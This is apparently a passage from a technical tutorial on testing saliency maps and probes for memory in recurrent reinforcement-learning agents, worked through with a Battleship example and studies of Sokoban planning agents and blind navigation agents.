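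Values in the recurrent state or gates that are close to their limits can indicate saturation, in which case the gradient may be too small. A better check is to fade the cue gradually towards a neutral value and recompute the gradient at each step. If the gradient rises sharply along the way, the original map underestimated the cue.

### Gradients that are too large

Near the point where a memory switches from one resting state to the other, the gradient instead overstates the effect of a push. With $w=2$ and no input, the neuron can in principle stay balanced at 0. Each step then doubles the effect of a tiny push, so the gradient after 10 steps is 1,024. Based on this gradient, a push of 0.01 should raise the state by about 10, but the state stops rising at 1.9, its resting value.

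*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) attributes such jumps to the boundary between regions that lead to different resting states. Two states on opposite sides of the boundary can start close together and end far apart. A very bright frame may therefore mean that the memory was near the boundary, while the frames on which it was well inside one region are dark.

The typical sign of a misleading gradient is a single frame that dominates the saliency map but stops dominating it when the recording changes slightly. If the gradient multiplied by the size of a realistic change exceeds the largest possible change in the output, the gradient doesn't apply to changes of that size.

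### Blank maps in trained LSTMs

In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) tested whether gradient maps of LSTMs find the right time steps. They generated sequences of random noise with 100 time steps and 100 numbers per step. In one block of each sequence, they added 1 to the numbers if the sequence belonged to one class and subtracted 1 if it belonged to the other. They then trained networks to tell the classes apart.

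With the block in the middle, from step 30 to step 70, the LSTM classified 98.6% of the sequences correctly. It must have used the block, since the rest was noise, but its map had an overlap score of 0.000 with the input. The maps showed some importance in the last few steps and none earlier. With the block at the start, accuracy was 53.4%, close to guessing. The map was blank there too, but this may be correct, because the LSTM had apparently not learned to use the block.

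They also tried input-cell attention, an LSTM that can look directly at all earlier inputs at each step. With the block in the middle, it had an accuracy of 100% and an overlap of 0.124. The overlap score compares the map with the input itself, noise included, so even a perfect map would score well below 1. The score also depends on absolute brightness, so an LSTM map with the right pattern but tiny gradients could score 0.000 too.

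The brain-scan experiment in the same paper is more convincing. The networks had to identify a person's task from a scan that also included a rest period afterwards. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, yet more than 70% of the inputs that the LSTM's map ranked in the top 10% came from that period. Removing these top-ranked inputs lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the inputs ranked highest by the other network's map lowered it by 6%. The LSTM therefore depended more on inputs that its own map had missed.

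Input-cell attention can't correct the saliency map of an existing agent, because it requires training a different network. That network may solve the task differently, so its map is only indirect evidence about the original agent.

Ismail and colleagues explain the blank maps with a derivation that overstates the decay. An LSTM has a cell state $c_t$, a forget gate $f_t$ that controls how much of the cell state it keeps, and an output gate $o_t$. The derivation multiplies the gradient at every step by approximately

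$$o_t\,(1-\tanh^2 c_t)\,f_t$$

But the cell state passes directly between steps, so each step along this route contributes only $f_t$. The other two terms apply once, when the network reads out the cell state at the end. For $o_t=1$, $c_t=1$ and $f_t=0.99$, the printed factor leaves about $10^{-19}$ of the gradient after 50 steps, while the corrected calculation leaves 25%. So LSTM maps don't necessarily go blank. The forget-gate values in the recorded game show how much decay to expect along this route.

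### The same information in several frames

If the cursor passed over the miss at B3 on steps 6 and 25, either frame is enough to store it. Suppose the memory holds $\tanh(5(x_6+x_{25}))$, with both cues equal to 1. The gradient for each frame is about 0.00000004. Deleting one frame changes the stored value by only 0.0001, but deleting both changes it from 1 to 0. The memory needs at least one of the two frames, but gradients and single-frame deletion would both suggest that neither matters.

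*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) similarly notes that if removing the inputs a saliency map picked doesn't change the network's accuracy, the map may have picked the wrong inputs, or the remaining ones may be enough for the network to answer correctly.

Redundancy can also make individual gradients small without saturation. If a policy on the open Battleship board averages the 35 images that show the marker at B3, each image has only about 3% of the influence. Because the marker is always in the same place, this is easy to correct by summing each pixel's signed gradients over all 35 images and then taking the absolute value. This gives the effect of a small change to the marker in every image at once. If the sum is large while the individual gradients are small, the influence is spread over many frames.

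### Images that never occur

A gradient measures the effect of changing one pixel alone, but the game draws whole markers. Suppose two pixels $p$ and $q$ of a marker always have the same brightness, and the output contains the term $10p-10q$. The term is always zero in real games, but its gradients with respect to $p$ and $q$ are 10 and −10, so both pixels are bright on the saliency map. Training doesn't necessarily remove such a term, because it has no effect on the agent's score.

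A researcher can test for this with two images the game can really produce, such as the same board with a HIT and with a MISS at B3. They subtract one image from the other, multiply the difference at each pixel by the gradient there, and sum the results. The sum estimates the effect of changing one image into the other, although saturation can still make the estimate far too small. In the example, the two contributions cancel and the sum is zero. Researchers can also check which pixels never vary in the recorded games, because a bright pixel that always has the same value can't explain why the agent acted differently in two of those games.

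### Comparison with untrained networks

A saliency map can look reasonable and still have little to do with what the network has learned. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) mention this known criticism in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, citing Adebayo and colleagues (2018). According to Ismail and colleagues, that work measured how much saliency changes when the network's parameters or the training labels are random. If a map hardly changes after random weights replace the trained ones, it can't be evidence of what training produced.

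Comparison with random weights is particularly useful for memory maps because many networks favour recent frames before any training. If the one-number memory starts with its factor of 0.9, the past already has a 45% share of the absolute gradient. One can run the same recorded games through several untrained copies of the network and plot their recall densities behind that of the trained one. If the densities look the same, their shape probably comes from the architecture, but the trained agent may still use its memory, since the initial rate of forgetting may happen to suit the task. A clear difference shows that training changed the map, but the map can still fail to show a saturated cue.

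It may also help to randomise only the memory and keep the trained image encoder. If the outlines of the markers remain just as bright, they probably come from the encoder and are weak evidence of what the memory does.

Beylier and colleagues use a milder version of this comparison. They compute maps at many points during training on a fixed set of inputs, so any change must come from the weights. They also add up the saliency of all the pixels in an object, such as the ball in Pong, and repeat their main results with several saliency methods. They study objects within observations, but the same procedure would show when during training an agent starts to depend on old frames.

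### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients solve the simple saturation problem by looking at more than one point. The method starts from a neutral input called the baseline, changes it gradually into the actual input, and averages the gradients along the way. It then multiplies the average by the total change in the input. For input $x_i$ with baseline $\bar{x}_i$ and output $F$,

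$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-\bar{x}_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the cue stored as $\tanh(5x)$ and a baseline of 0, this gives 0.9999 instead of 0.0009. The contributions of all inputs add up to the difference between the output and the output at the baseline, which makes errors in the calculation easy to spot. Averaging over 50 points takes 50 backward passes per output, or 250 for the five actions in Battleship.

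The result depends on the baseline. If $x=1$ means a miss and $x=-1$ a hit, a baseline of 0 gives 1.0 for the miss, and a baseline of −1 gives 2.0. Both are correct, but they measure the effects of different changes. In Battleship, a covered tile is a sensible baseline for testing whether it mattered that the agent had fired at B3, and a HIT marker is a sensible one for testing whether it mattered that the shot missed. Ismail and colleagues note that researchers often set the baseline to zero. For images this usually means black, so any pixel that is already black gets a contribution of zero, even if the agent depends on it being black. The path from baseline to input also passes through half-faded markers that the game never shows.

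Integrated gradients can still fail for a memory like the neuron of Bengio and colleagues. Let $w=2$, and suppose the neuron starts at its negative resting value, −1.915. On step 1, a cue of size 3 pushes it to 1.085, after which it settles at 1.915. By step 30, the output $\tanh(a_{30})$ is 0.96, compared with −0.96 without the cue. As the cue increases from 0 to 3, the final output barely changes until the cue reaches 1.915, then jumps within a few billionths of the path. A calculation with 1,000 evenly spaced points misses the jump and gives the cue an attribution of almost zero.

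The contributions should add up to 1.91 but come to almost nothing, which reveals the problem. Using more points rarely helps when the jump is this narrow. It is easier to run the network with and without the cue and compare the outputs.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and divides it among the inputs, one layer at a time. In the usual rule for a sum, each part receives relevance in proportion to its contribution. If a memory holds 1.0, of which 0.9 came from the previous step and 0.1 from the current image, the previous step receives 90% of the memory's relevance and the image receives 10%. The method passes relevance through a tanh unchanged, even where the tanh is flat. It takes about as much compute as a gradient, and Beylier and colleagues chose it as their main method partly because it gives sharper maps.

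Gates need an extra rule because they multiply the content instead of adding to it. A common rule for LSTMs assigns all the relevance to the content and none to the gate. The map then shows where the stored content came from, but not which frame made the network keep or erase it. If frame 10 opens a gate that lets in a stored marker, it gets no relevance through that gate, even if it was essential.

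Contributions with opposite signs also cause problems. If a memory adds 1.0 and −0.9 to get 0.1, their shares are 1,000% and −900%. A small constant in the denominator can limit such values, but it also removes some of the relevance. In the neuron example, the cue of 3 opposes a resting value of −1.915. The cue receives a relevance of 2.65 and the starting state receives −1.69, which sum to the output of 0.96. The method detects the cue, but the effect of removing it is 1.91, not 2.65.

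Ismail and colleagues used plain gradients in their 2019 paper to represent more complex methods, reasoning that one version of relevance propagation amounts to a backward pass with modified gradients. But the modification can change the result a lot. In the neuron example, the ordinary gradient is about $10^{-23}$ and the relevance is 2.65, so a relevance map can show a signal even when the gradient map is blank.

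### Shapley values over time steps

Shapley values come from a method for dividing a payoff among cooperating players, which here are the frames. The method replaces every frame with a baseline, restores the real frames one at a time in a random order, and records how much the output changes at each step. A frame's Shapley value is the average change in output when it is restored, taken over all possible orders. As with integrated gradients, the values add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output.

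With two copies of the marker at B3, the frame restored first raises the stored value from 0 to almost 1, and the other adds almost nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5. For the examples in this section, the four methods compare as follows:

| | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Relevance propagation | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated cue | 0.0009 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
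| Cue held by the neuron until step 30 | $10^{-23}$ | about 0 | 2.65 | 1.91 |
| Each of two redundant cues | 0.00000004 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Shapley values work well in all three cases because they measure the effect of whole frames rather than tiny changes. But a value of 0.5 doesn't show whether one frame would have been enough. Two redundant cues get 0.5 each, and so do two frames showing a key and a door when the output is 1 only if the agent remembers both. Deleting one frame at a time would distinguish these cases, because the output barely changes when the cues are redundant but drops to 0 when the agent needs both.

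With 41 frames, an exact computation covers about 2.2 trillion combinations of real and replaced frames. Sampling 1,000 random orders instead takes 41,000 runs through the network and produces only an estimate. Grouping all frames older than a cut-off reduces the work but gives only one value for the whole group. Replacing frames also creates histories that the game may never produce, such as one where a marker disappears and comes back, and the network may respond to them unusually.

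### How the methods did in a benchmark

The 2020 benchmark by Ismail and colleagues compared ten saliency methods, including gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley sampling, but not relevance propagation. Its artificial sequences had 50 steps of 50 numbers each, again with an informative block hidden in noise or other signals. It tested the methods on LSTMs with and without input-cell attention, convolutional networks and transformers, and reported results only for networks with accuracy above 95%.

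The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. For the ordinary LSTM, removing the inputs that any of the methods ranked highest lowered accuracy about as much as removing randomly ranked ones. This is a reason not to expect too much from more complex methods. However, in some datasets more than 35% of the inputs were informative, so an LSTM could lose many of them and still answer correctly, which may partly explain the result.

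Across all the networks, the methods were generally better at finding the informative time steps than the informative numbers within them, and they often highlighted almost everything in an important step. This suggests that in an agent's memory map, a frame's total saliency is more reliable than the pattern across its pixels, although an image encoder might behave differently from networks that read 50 separate signals.

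Ismail and colleagues propose a correction called temporal saliency rescaling. It sets one time step to zero, recomputes the whole saliency map, and uses the total change in the map as that step's importance. It then does the same for individual features and multiplies the two scores. With a convolutional network and plain gradients, this raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 0.331 to 0.399 when the block was fixed, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved.

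The correction helps with saturation. When the cue in $\tanh(5x)$ changes from 1 to 0, its gradient rises from 0.0009 to 5, so the step gets a high score. But if the memory and the layers around it are linear, the gradients don't depend on the inputs. Setting a step to zero then leaves the map unchanged, so every step scores zero, even if the output depends entirely on one of them. The correction also requires a new map for every step, and scoring each of the 49,152 numbers in a Battleship image separately would require tens of thousands more maps.

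## Testing a map by altering the past

If frame 6 is bright on the map for step 40, this suggests that changing frame 6 would have changed the Q values at step 40. The gradient only supports this for tiny changes. To test larger ones, a researcher can alter the frame in the saved game, run the game through the network again and compare the Q values.

Researchers used to rarely test their interpretations of saliency maps with experiments. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about game-playing agents that rested on saliency maps. Only three of the claims came with further experiments. Some claims were too vague to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. They recommend that researchers making such claims specify what is salient, what the agent has learned from it, and what behaviour results.

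They then tested three claims by changing the state of the game. In Breakout, the maps highlighted the tunnel through the wall of bricks, which suggested that the agent was aiming at it. If so, the tunnel should have stayed bright when the whole brick pattern moved sideways, but it became dimmer on the left and brighter on the right. In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's icon. Altering the score, such as by fixing it or replacing it with random numbers, reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, while the brightness of the score stayed about the same. The third claim was that enemies become brighter as they get closer to the player, but moving them closer or further away had almost no effect on their brightness.

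The Amidar score is the most convincing of the three because it involves a change in what the agent achieved. The Breakout test compares one saliency map with another and doesn't measure where the agent sent the ball. An agent could also have learned to aim at tunnels only where it usually digs them.

These agents had no memory. Atrey and colleagues expect repeated interventions to work poorly on recurrent agents, which can remember earlier interventions. Replaying the game from the start for each intervention avoids this problem. The tests below are ordered roughly by how much they reveal about what the agent remembers, starting with the least.

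### Scaling the recurrent state

In 2017, Greydanus and colleagues tried the simplest test, shrinking the LSTM's cell state by 1% and measuring how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball met the paddle. This is plausible because the agent needs to know where the ball is heading, which a single image doesn't show. In Space Invaders, the role of memory was less clear.

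The policy might be most sensitive to any perturbation just before contact. A simple control would be to shrink the image encoder's output by 1% on the same step that the cell state is perturbed. If both effects peak just before contact, the peak may only show that the choice of action is easily changed then. If the effect of perturbing the cell state grows much more than the effect of perturbing the encoder's output, memory probably matters more at that point.

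Such a small change is also close to a gradient. If $c_i$ are the entries of the cell state, the change in an output $y$ is approximately

$$\Delta y \approx -0.01\sum_i c_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial c_i}$$

The test therefore underestimates saturated memories, as gradients do. For the neuron that stores a bit at a resting value of 1.915, shrinking the state by 1% lowers the output by 0.0016, while flipping the bit lowers it by 1.91. Contributions from different entries can also cancel. Because the test gives one number for the whole memory, it can't show which past frame matters.

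### Replacing one frame

One can test a particular frame by adding noise to it. If the noise is very weak, the result should agree with the map. When each pixel value gets independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of a Q value is about $\sigma^2$ times the sum of that frame's squared gradients. A mismatch suggests an error in the code. Stronger noise tests the response to larger changes, which the gradient doesn't cover, but the result is hard to interpret.

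The network has never seen such an image, so the encoder may turn it into 512 numbers unlike any it produces for real frames, and the memory then carries those numbers forward. A large effect on step 40 shows that an abnormal input can disturb later decisions, but not that the policy normally uses what was on frame 6. Wang and colleagues shuffled early frames as well as adding noise, to rule out the encoder as the cause. It also helps to compare the encoder's output for the noisy frame with its outputs for many real ones. If the noisy frame's output lies far outside the range of the others, the effect may have started in the encoder.

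Covering part of the image with a grey square has a similar problem. Greydanus and colleagues point out that a square adds edges and colour, and might make a classifier more confident that it sees an elephant. They blurred patches instead, to add as little new information as possible. Their formula alters only the current frame, but it also works for an older one if the network then reruns every later step. However, the game would not display a blurred marker either.

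A better replacement is an image the game can produce. On the hidden Battleship board, one can change the MISS at B3 on frame 6 into a HIT. The encoder has seen many of both, so an effect on step 40 is much more likely to come from what the marker means. The edit also allows a more specific prediction, because a hit suggests more of the ship lies next to B3, and the Q values should therefore shift towards moves in that direction. A shift in another direction would show that the decision depends on the frame, but not that the policy uses the marker sensibly.

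Even this edit can change more than intended. On the open board, the marker also appears in frames 7 to 40, so all 35 frames need the same edit to avoid a contradictory history. On the hidden board, every later frame where the cursor is back at B3 also needs the edit. The saved actions may be a problem too, because an agent that had just scored a hit would probably have fired at a neighbouring tile instead of moving away. In that case, the altered game obeys the rules but contains behaviour that the policy rarely encountered in training.

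### Reordering frames

Shuffling past frames leaves each image intact, so the encoder produces the same outputs for them as in normal play. Any effect on a later decision must come from how the memory combines those outputs. But the shuffled sequence may be impossible in a real game. In a shuffled Battleship game, the cursor jumps across the board, and those jumps may cause the effect. An order that the rules allow is safer, such as a second game in which the agent fires at the same two tiles in the opposite order.

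The result can mislead in both directions. A memory that only counts misses gives the same Q values in any order, even if those values depend heavily on the count. The output of a fading memory changes with the order, even if the order carries no useful information. In the one-number memory, an observation from 5 steps ago has a weight of 0.059 and one from 25 steps ago has a weight of 0.007, so swapping the two changes the output if they differ.

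### Cutting the history

A window ablation rebuilds the recurrent state at every step from only the last $m$ observations, starting from an empty memory. If the score drops, either the policy relied on information from earlier observations or the truncation itself disrupted it.

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) used this test on LSTM agents that had to reach a given point in an unfamiliar house while sensing only their own movement. The agents succeeded 95% of the time with their full memory, but almost never when limited to a single observation. Their performance kept improving until the memory window reached about 1,000 steps, in which they travelled 89 metres on average.

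The confound is that an agent in the middle of an episode gets a memory that looks as if the episode began $m$ steps ago. Anything it tracks from the start, such as elapsed time, will be wrong. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) shows how much this can matter for agents with a short buffer of recent steps and a summary carried between segments of experience. On two tasks, clearing the summary made these agents perform well below agents trained without one, although both groups still had the buffer. The loss of information alone therefore can't explain the full drop. The agents had learned to rely on the summary and didn't switch to the strategy that works without it.

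Training new agents with a fixed window avoids this confound. Wijmans and colleagues trained agents with windows of up to 256 steps, the largest they could manage, and found that even these did not match an agent with unlimited memory. This is good evidence that the task benefits from a long memory, but because it comes from different agents, one still has to cut the original agent's own history to learn what that agent depends on.

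Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested windows of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 observations on the policies for which they had computed Temporal Range. They conclude that scores recover once the window exceeds the Temporal Range. The copying tasks provide the clearest check, because copying the observation from $k$ steps ago requires exactly $k+1$ observations. The last four columns give the window with the highest score for each policy:

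| Task | Smallest tested window that is long enough | LEM | GRU | LSTM | LinOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Copy-3 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Copy-5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Copy-10 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

In 12 of the 16 cases, the best window is the smallest one that contains the required observation. It is often much shorter than the Temporal Range. On Copy-1, the reported ranges run from 8.4 to 12.3 steps, but the best windows are 2 and 4. On CartPole, the LSTM has a range of 9.6 but does best with a single observation. The ablations therefore agree with the known lag of the task and are evidence against the published Temporal Range values. Some of the best scores are low, such as 0.23 for the GRU on Copy-10, so those cases are weak evidence.

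Something else also seems to be affecting the scores. On Copy-1, the GRU peaks at 1.000 with a window of two observations. If longer windows did equally well, its average over all seven windows would be at least 0.86, but it is 0.585. Some longer windows must have done much worse, even though they also contain the observation to copy. On RepeatFirst, LEM also peaks at 1.000 with a window of one observation, which can't contain an early value later in the episode. Until these results are explained, the ablations can't confirm much about memory.

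The explanation for CartPole is incomplete too. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues write that a window of one observation lowers performance, probably because the policies had adapted to having more observations. That may be true of LEM, but the GRU averages 1.000 over all windows, so its performance can't have dropped noticeably.

### A window that doubles the score

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also tested whether Temporal Range can help save memory when running a large network. They computed it on LEM networks with 128 hidden units and trained larger LEMs with 512 units on the same tasks. They ran the larger networks with a window length equal to the Temporal Range plus 1, rounded up, and with half that length. The baseline is the score with uninterrupted memory.

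| Task | Full window | Half window | Baseline score | Score, full window | Score, half window | Full window relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-3 | 14 | 7 | 0.934 | 0.970 | 0.838 | 104% |
| Copy-10 | 18 | 9 | 0.561 | 0.979 | 0.052 | 174% |
| Noisy Stateless CartPole | 14 | 7 | 0.474 | 0.953 | 0.637 | 201% |

They call the last column retention and treat high values as a success. But if the window merely kept the information the policy needs, the policy should behave about as before, with retention close to 100%. A policy whose score doubles is behaving very differently, so the baseline needs an explanation.

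Cutting the history doesn't change any weights, so the network that scored 0.979 on Copy-10 must already have learned to copy from 10 steps ago. Older observations may have interfered when its memory was uninterrupted. If so, the window corrects a fault in the policy, which is different from preserving its performance.

The baseline may also come from a different kind of run. The paper lists it as one of three evaluation regimes but labels it "Training". During training, PPO samples actions from the policy's probabilities, whereas evaluations often take the most probable action, and this alone could produce a large difference in scores. Running the large networks with an uninterrupted memory on the same trials, with actions chosen the same way, would test this. If they also scored about 0.98 on Copy-10, the original baseline was too low. If they stayed at 0.56, the old observations probably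 explain the difference.

The percentages are also hard to interpret because the scores are scaled between the lowest and highest values from the training runs. If the original scores ran from −1 to 1, then 0.474 and 0.953 would correspond to −0.05 and 0.91, and a ratio between them would be meaningless.

The half windows are meant to show that any window shorter than the recommended length loses important information. For Copy-10, the half window holds 9 observations but the task requires 11, so it had to fail. Any rule that recommended at least 11 would have passed this test. In the noisy CartPole task, the half window still beats the baseline by 34%. Copy-3 is the fairest test of retention because its baseline is high, but its full window is more than three times as long as necessary. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues leave causal perturbation checks to future work.

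### Swapping in another memory

The last test replaces the network's recurrent state with one from another episode. This is the same as replacing the whole past, and both pasts can be ones that really happened. But a swap doesn't show which frame caused the effect unless the two pasts differ in only one frame.

The current observation should be the same in both episodes. Otherwise the swap may combine an image of the cursor in one corner with a memory of it in another, and the mismatch could explain the result. In Battleship, one can play the same moves on two boards that differ only in whether part of a ship lies at B3. With the board hidden, the images from the two episodes are identical whenever the cursor is not on B3. Swapping the states just before step 40 then changes only what the memory holds about B3.

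Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, ran such a test on robot policies that store past observations. In one task, the robot has to return a block to the tray it came from, and both trays are empty when it chooses. They created 64 pairs of pasts that led to the same current input but required different trays. Changing the memory changed the action in every pair. The robot favoured the correct tray 73% of the time, but it did so for both pasts with all three random seeds in only 20 pairs. In another task, changing the memory changed the action in all 24 pairs, but the robot chose the same tray with both memories each time. A test that only measured whether the action changed would have counted all of these pairs as successful uses of memory.

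In a further experiment, they replaced a robot's stored history in the middle of a task and let it continue. They tested two policies, with 48 runs each. When the new history came from an episode that required the other tray, the robot went for that tray in every run. When they reloaded the robot's own history, 48 of 48 and 47 of 48 runs succeeded, so the replacement procedure itself did little damage. In one set of runs, the robot's first action after an early swap favoured neither tray, but it later went to the tray from the swapped-in history. It is therefore worth letting the game continue if a swap seems to have no immediate effect.

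Without controls, even a swap can make a policy appear to use a memory when it doesn't. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested a robot policy that reads records from an earlier attempt at a colour-memory task. Exact repeats gave the same outcome in all 388 cases. Changing the stored numbers by the smallest amount the computer can represent changed 11.9% of the outcomes, though the procedure for inserting the altered record may have contributed. Swapping in records with a different fact changed many outcomes, but had no clear additional effect compared with control records that differed but contained the same fact. The policy was scoring close to chance, so it may not have been using the fact at all.

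Luo and colleagues also count how many individual outcomes change, separately from the change in the average score. If a swap turns 20 wins into losses and 20 losses into wins, the average score stays the same even though the memory affected 40 games.

### A protocol for one map

Suppose the map for step 40 highlights frame 6 on the hidden Battleship board. The following steps test whether the agent uses the miss at B3:

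1. Write down the claim and what would refute it before running anything. For example: "With a HIT at B3 instead of a MISS, the mean-centred Q values on step 40 shift towards moves that lead to B3's neighbours." If the Q values don't shift, or shift the other way, the claim is wrong.
2. Replay the game without changes several times. Any variation between replays is the smallest effect that the test can detect. If the policy uses random numbers, keep them the same in every run. In the physical robot tests by Zhang and colleagues, changing the random seed altered the action almost nine times as much as swapping the memory.
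3. Add very weak noise to frame 6 and compare the result with the gradient. This checks the code.
4. Change the MISS into a HIT on every frame that shows B3. Record the change in each Q value and whether the best action changes. Compare this with the change that the gradients predict for the same edit.
5. Make the same kind of edit to at least 19 randomly chosen frames that show a different miss, using other games if one has too few. Choose frames of about the same age as frame 6, because recent frames tend to have more influence anyway. If frame 6 were no different from the others, it would have the largest effect of all 20 only 5% of the time.
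6. Edit some frames that are dark on the map, first one at a time and then together. A large effect suggests that the map missed a saturated or redundant memory.
7. Swap in the recurrent state from a matched game with a hit at B3. As a control, swap in one from a game where B3 was also a miss but the cursor took a different route and arrived at the same tile on the same step. The first swap should have a larger effect, and in the predicted direction.
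8. Let the altered games continue and see where the agent goes. From this point on, the game must produce new images in response to the agent's actions. The unaltered game needs to continue from the same step with the same random numbers for comparison.
9. Repeat the test on decisions picked at random from other games, before looking at their maps. Report how many changed as predicted, how many changed in another way and how many stayed the same.

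Steps 4 and 5 require about 20 replays of a 40-step game, so there is little reason to publish a map without them. The matched games in step 7 take more work because someone has to construct them. Frame 6 may pass step 5 while the two swaps in step 7 have equally large effects. In that case, the decision is sensitive to the frame, but the claim that the agent uses the miss at B3 has failed.

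## Finding out what the memory contains

If frame 6 is bright on the map for step 40, the Battleship agent's Q values depend on that frame, but the memory may have kept anything from the exact position of the miss to a running count of misses. Finding out which requires examining the recurrent state itself. The most common way is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact from the recurrent state, such as whether there was a miss at B3. The policy's weights stay frozen during this training.

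### Plans in a Sokoban agent's memory

Some of the most detailed studies of this kind use Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent with three recurrent layers that each update three times before every move. Each layer's memory is a grid of 8 by 8 squares, like the board, with 32 numbers per square. They wanted to know whether it contains a plan, and proceeded as follows:

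1. Choose a fact to look for. For each square, they asked whether the agent will later push a box off it, and if so in which direction. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never.
2. Let the agent play 3,000 levels and save its memory at every step. Afterwards, label each square with what actually happened.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the 32 numbers at that square. With five answers, it has only 160 weights, so it can't do much work of its own.
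4. Test it on 1,000 new levels, and compare it with a probe that gets the current observation instead of the memory.

They also probed for the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square. For both facts, the probes on the memory did far better than those on the observation. The observation probes are a weak baseline, because a linear probe looking at one square of the board can't trace a route. More interestingly, the predictions improved when the agent had to wait five steps before its first move. The board didn't change during that time, so the agent must have been refining something in its memory.

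To test whether the agent follows this plan, Bush and colleagues edited it. A probe has a list of 32 weights for each answer, and adding the list for "never" to the memory at a square pushes it towards that answer. They built levels with a short and a long route, then added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of about the same size.

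| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random edits, the control, worked about 30% of the time in most cases, so a success rate of 56% is less impressive than it sounds.

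In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a simpler description of another network with the same design. Its memory has 96 channels, each with one number per square. They inspected every channel and concluded that 59 hold parts of the plan. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Some of the 59 are long-term channels, which hold parts of the plan for later. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second push until the first is done, and then the second push moves to a short-term channel.

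To check their labels, they erased what the channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current observation. Erasing the 59 plan channels lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased a random 37 of the plan channels, which lowered the share by 41.3%.

Taufeeque and colleagues could also change the agent's next action by editing the channels, and this worked better than editing along the directions that probes had found. The success rate was 86.3% versus 82.5% for channels that track boxes, and 53.2% versus 20.7% for those that track the agent. They explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Probes are trained only to predict, so nothing in their training discourages this.

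No saliency map could have shown this plan. Sokoban is fully observable, and the memory holds the result of a calculation, which doesn't appear in any past image. A map might highlight the frames during which the agent planned, but it would show walls and boxes, not the route.

### What a probe score leaves open

The chain rule shows how a probe and a map can disagree. For a decision on step 40,

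$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial o_6}=\frac{\partial Q}{\partial h_{39}}\,\frac{\partial h_{39}}{\partial o_6}$$

The last factor describes the trace that frame 6 left in the memory, and the factor before it describes how the Q values respond to the memory. A probe depends only on the trace, so if the Q values don't respond to that part of the memory, the probe can be perfectly accurate while the gradient is zero.

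A probe can recover information from a network's memory even when the network hasn't learned to use it. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) tested whether rewarding agents for exploring makes the facts they need easier to read from their memory. On MemoryS13, where the agent has to remember a cue, a probe recovered the cue from an untrained recurrent network with scores of 0.94 to 1.00. The network's random weights mix every input into its state, and different cues leave different traces. A perfect score for the trained agent would therefore not have been evidence that training taught it to remember the cue.

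The same study used two more controls, a probe on the current observation and a probe trained on shuffled labels. On another task, MysteryPath, the observation probe scored 0.58 because the screen marks some of the relevant tiles, so only the part of a score above 0.58 can come from memory. The study also kept all steps of an episode in either the training or the test data, because otherwise a probe could score well by recognising episodes from training.

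A probe's results also depend on the games used to train it. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) probed agents for the hidden state of small artificial tasks. When the probes were trained on recordings of the agents' own play, 106 tasks showed a gap in how well the agents tracked that state. When they were trained on random play, 102 of those tasks still showed a gap, and so did ten others. In those ten, the agents' own play covered such a narrow range of situations that probes trained on it had overstated how well the agents tracked the state.

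A low score is just as easy to misread. The memory may hold the fact in a form that a linear probe can't use. A larger probe might be able to use it, but could also work out the answer itself from other information in the memory. The form may also change, a possibility that *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) considers in a drone policy that hands over control for a while and then gets it back. A probe trained on normal flights may do worse after an interruption because the memory has lost information, or because it now encodes the same information differently. To distinguish between these, the study also trains a separate probe on the interrupted flights. If that probe does well, the information is still there.

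### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Wijmans and colleagues ran several further experiments on what their blind navigation agents, which sense only their own movement, store in memory. A linear probe detected with 98% accuracy whether the last action had led to a collision, although the agents have no collision sensor. A probe using only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers reached 96%. Wijmans and colleagues compare this with 50% for random guessing, but always giving the more common answer would be a better baseline.

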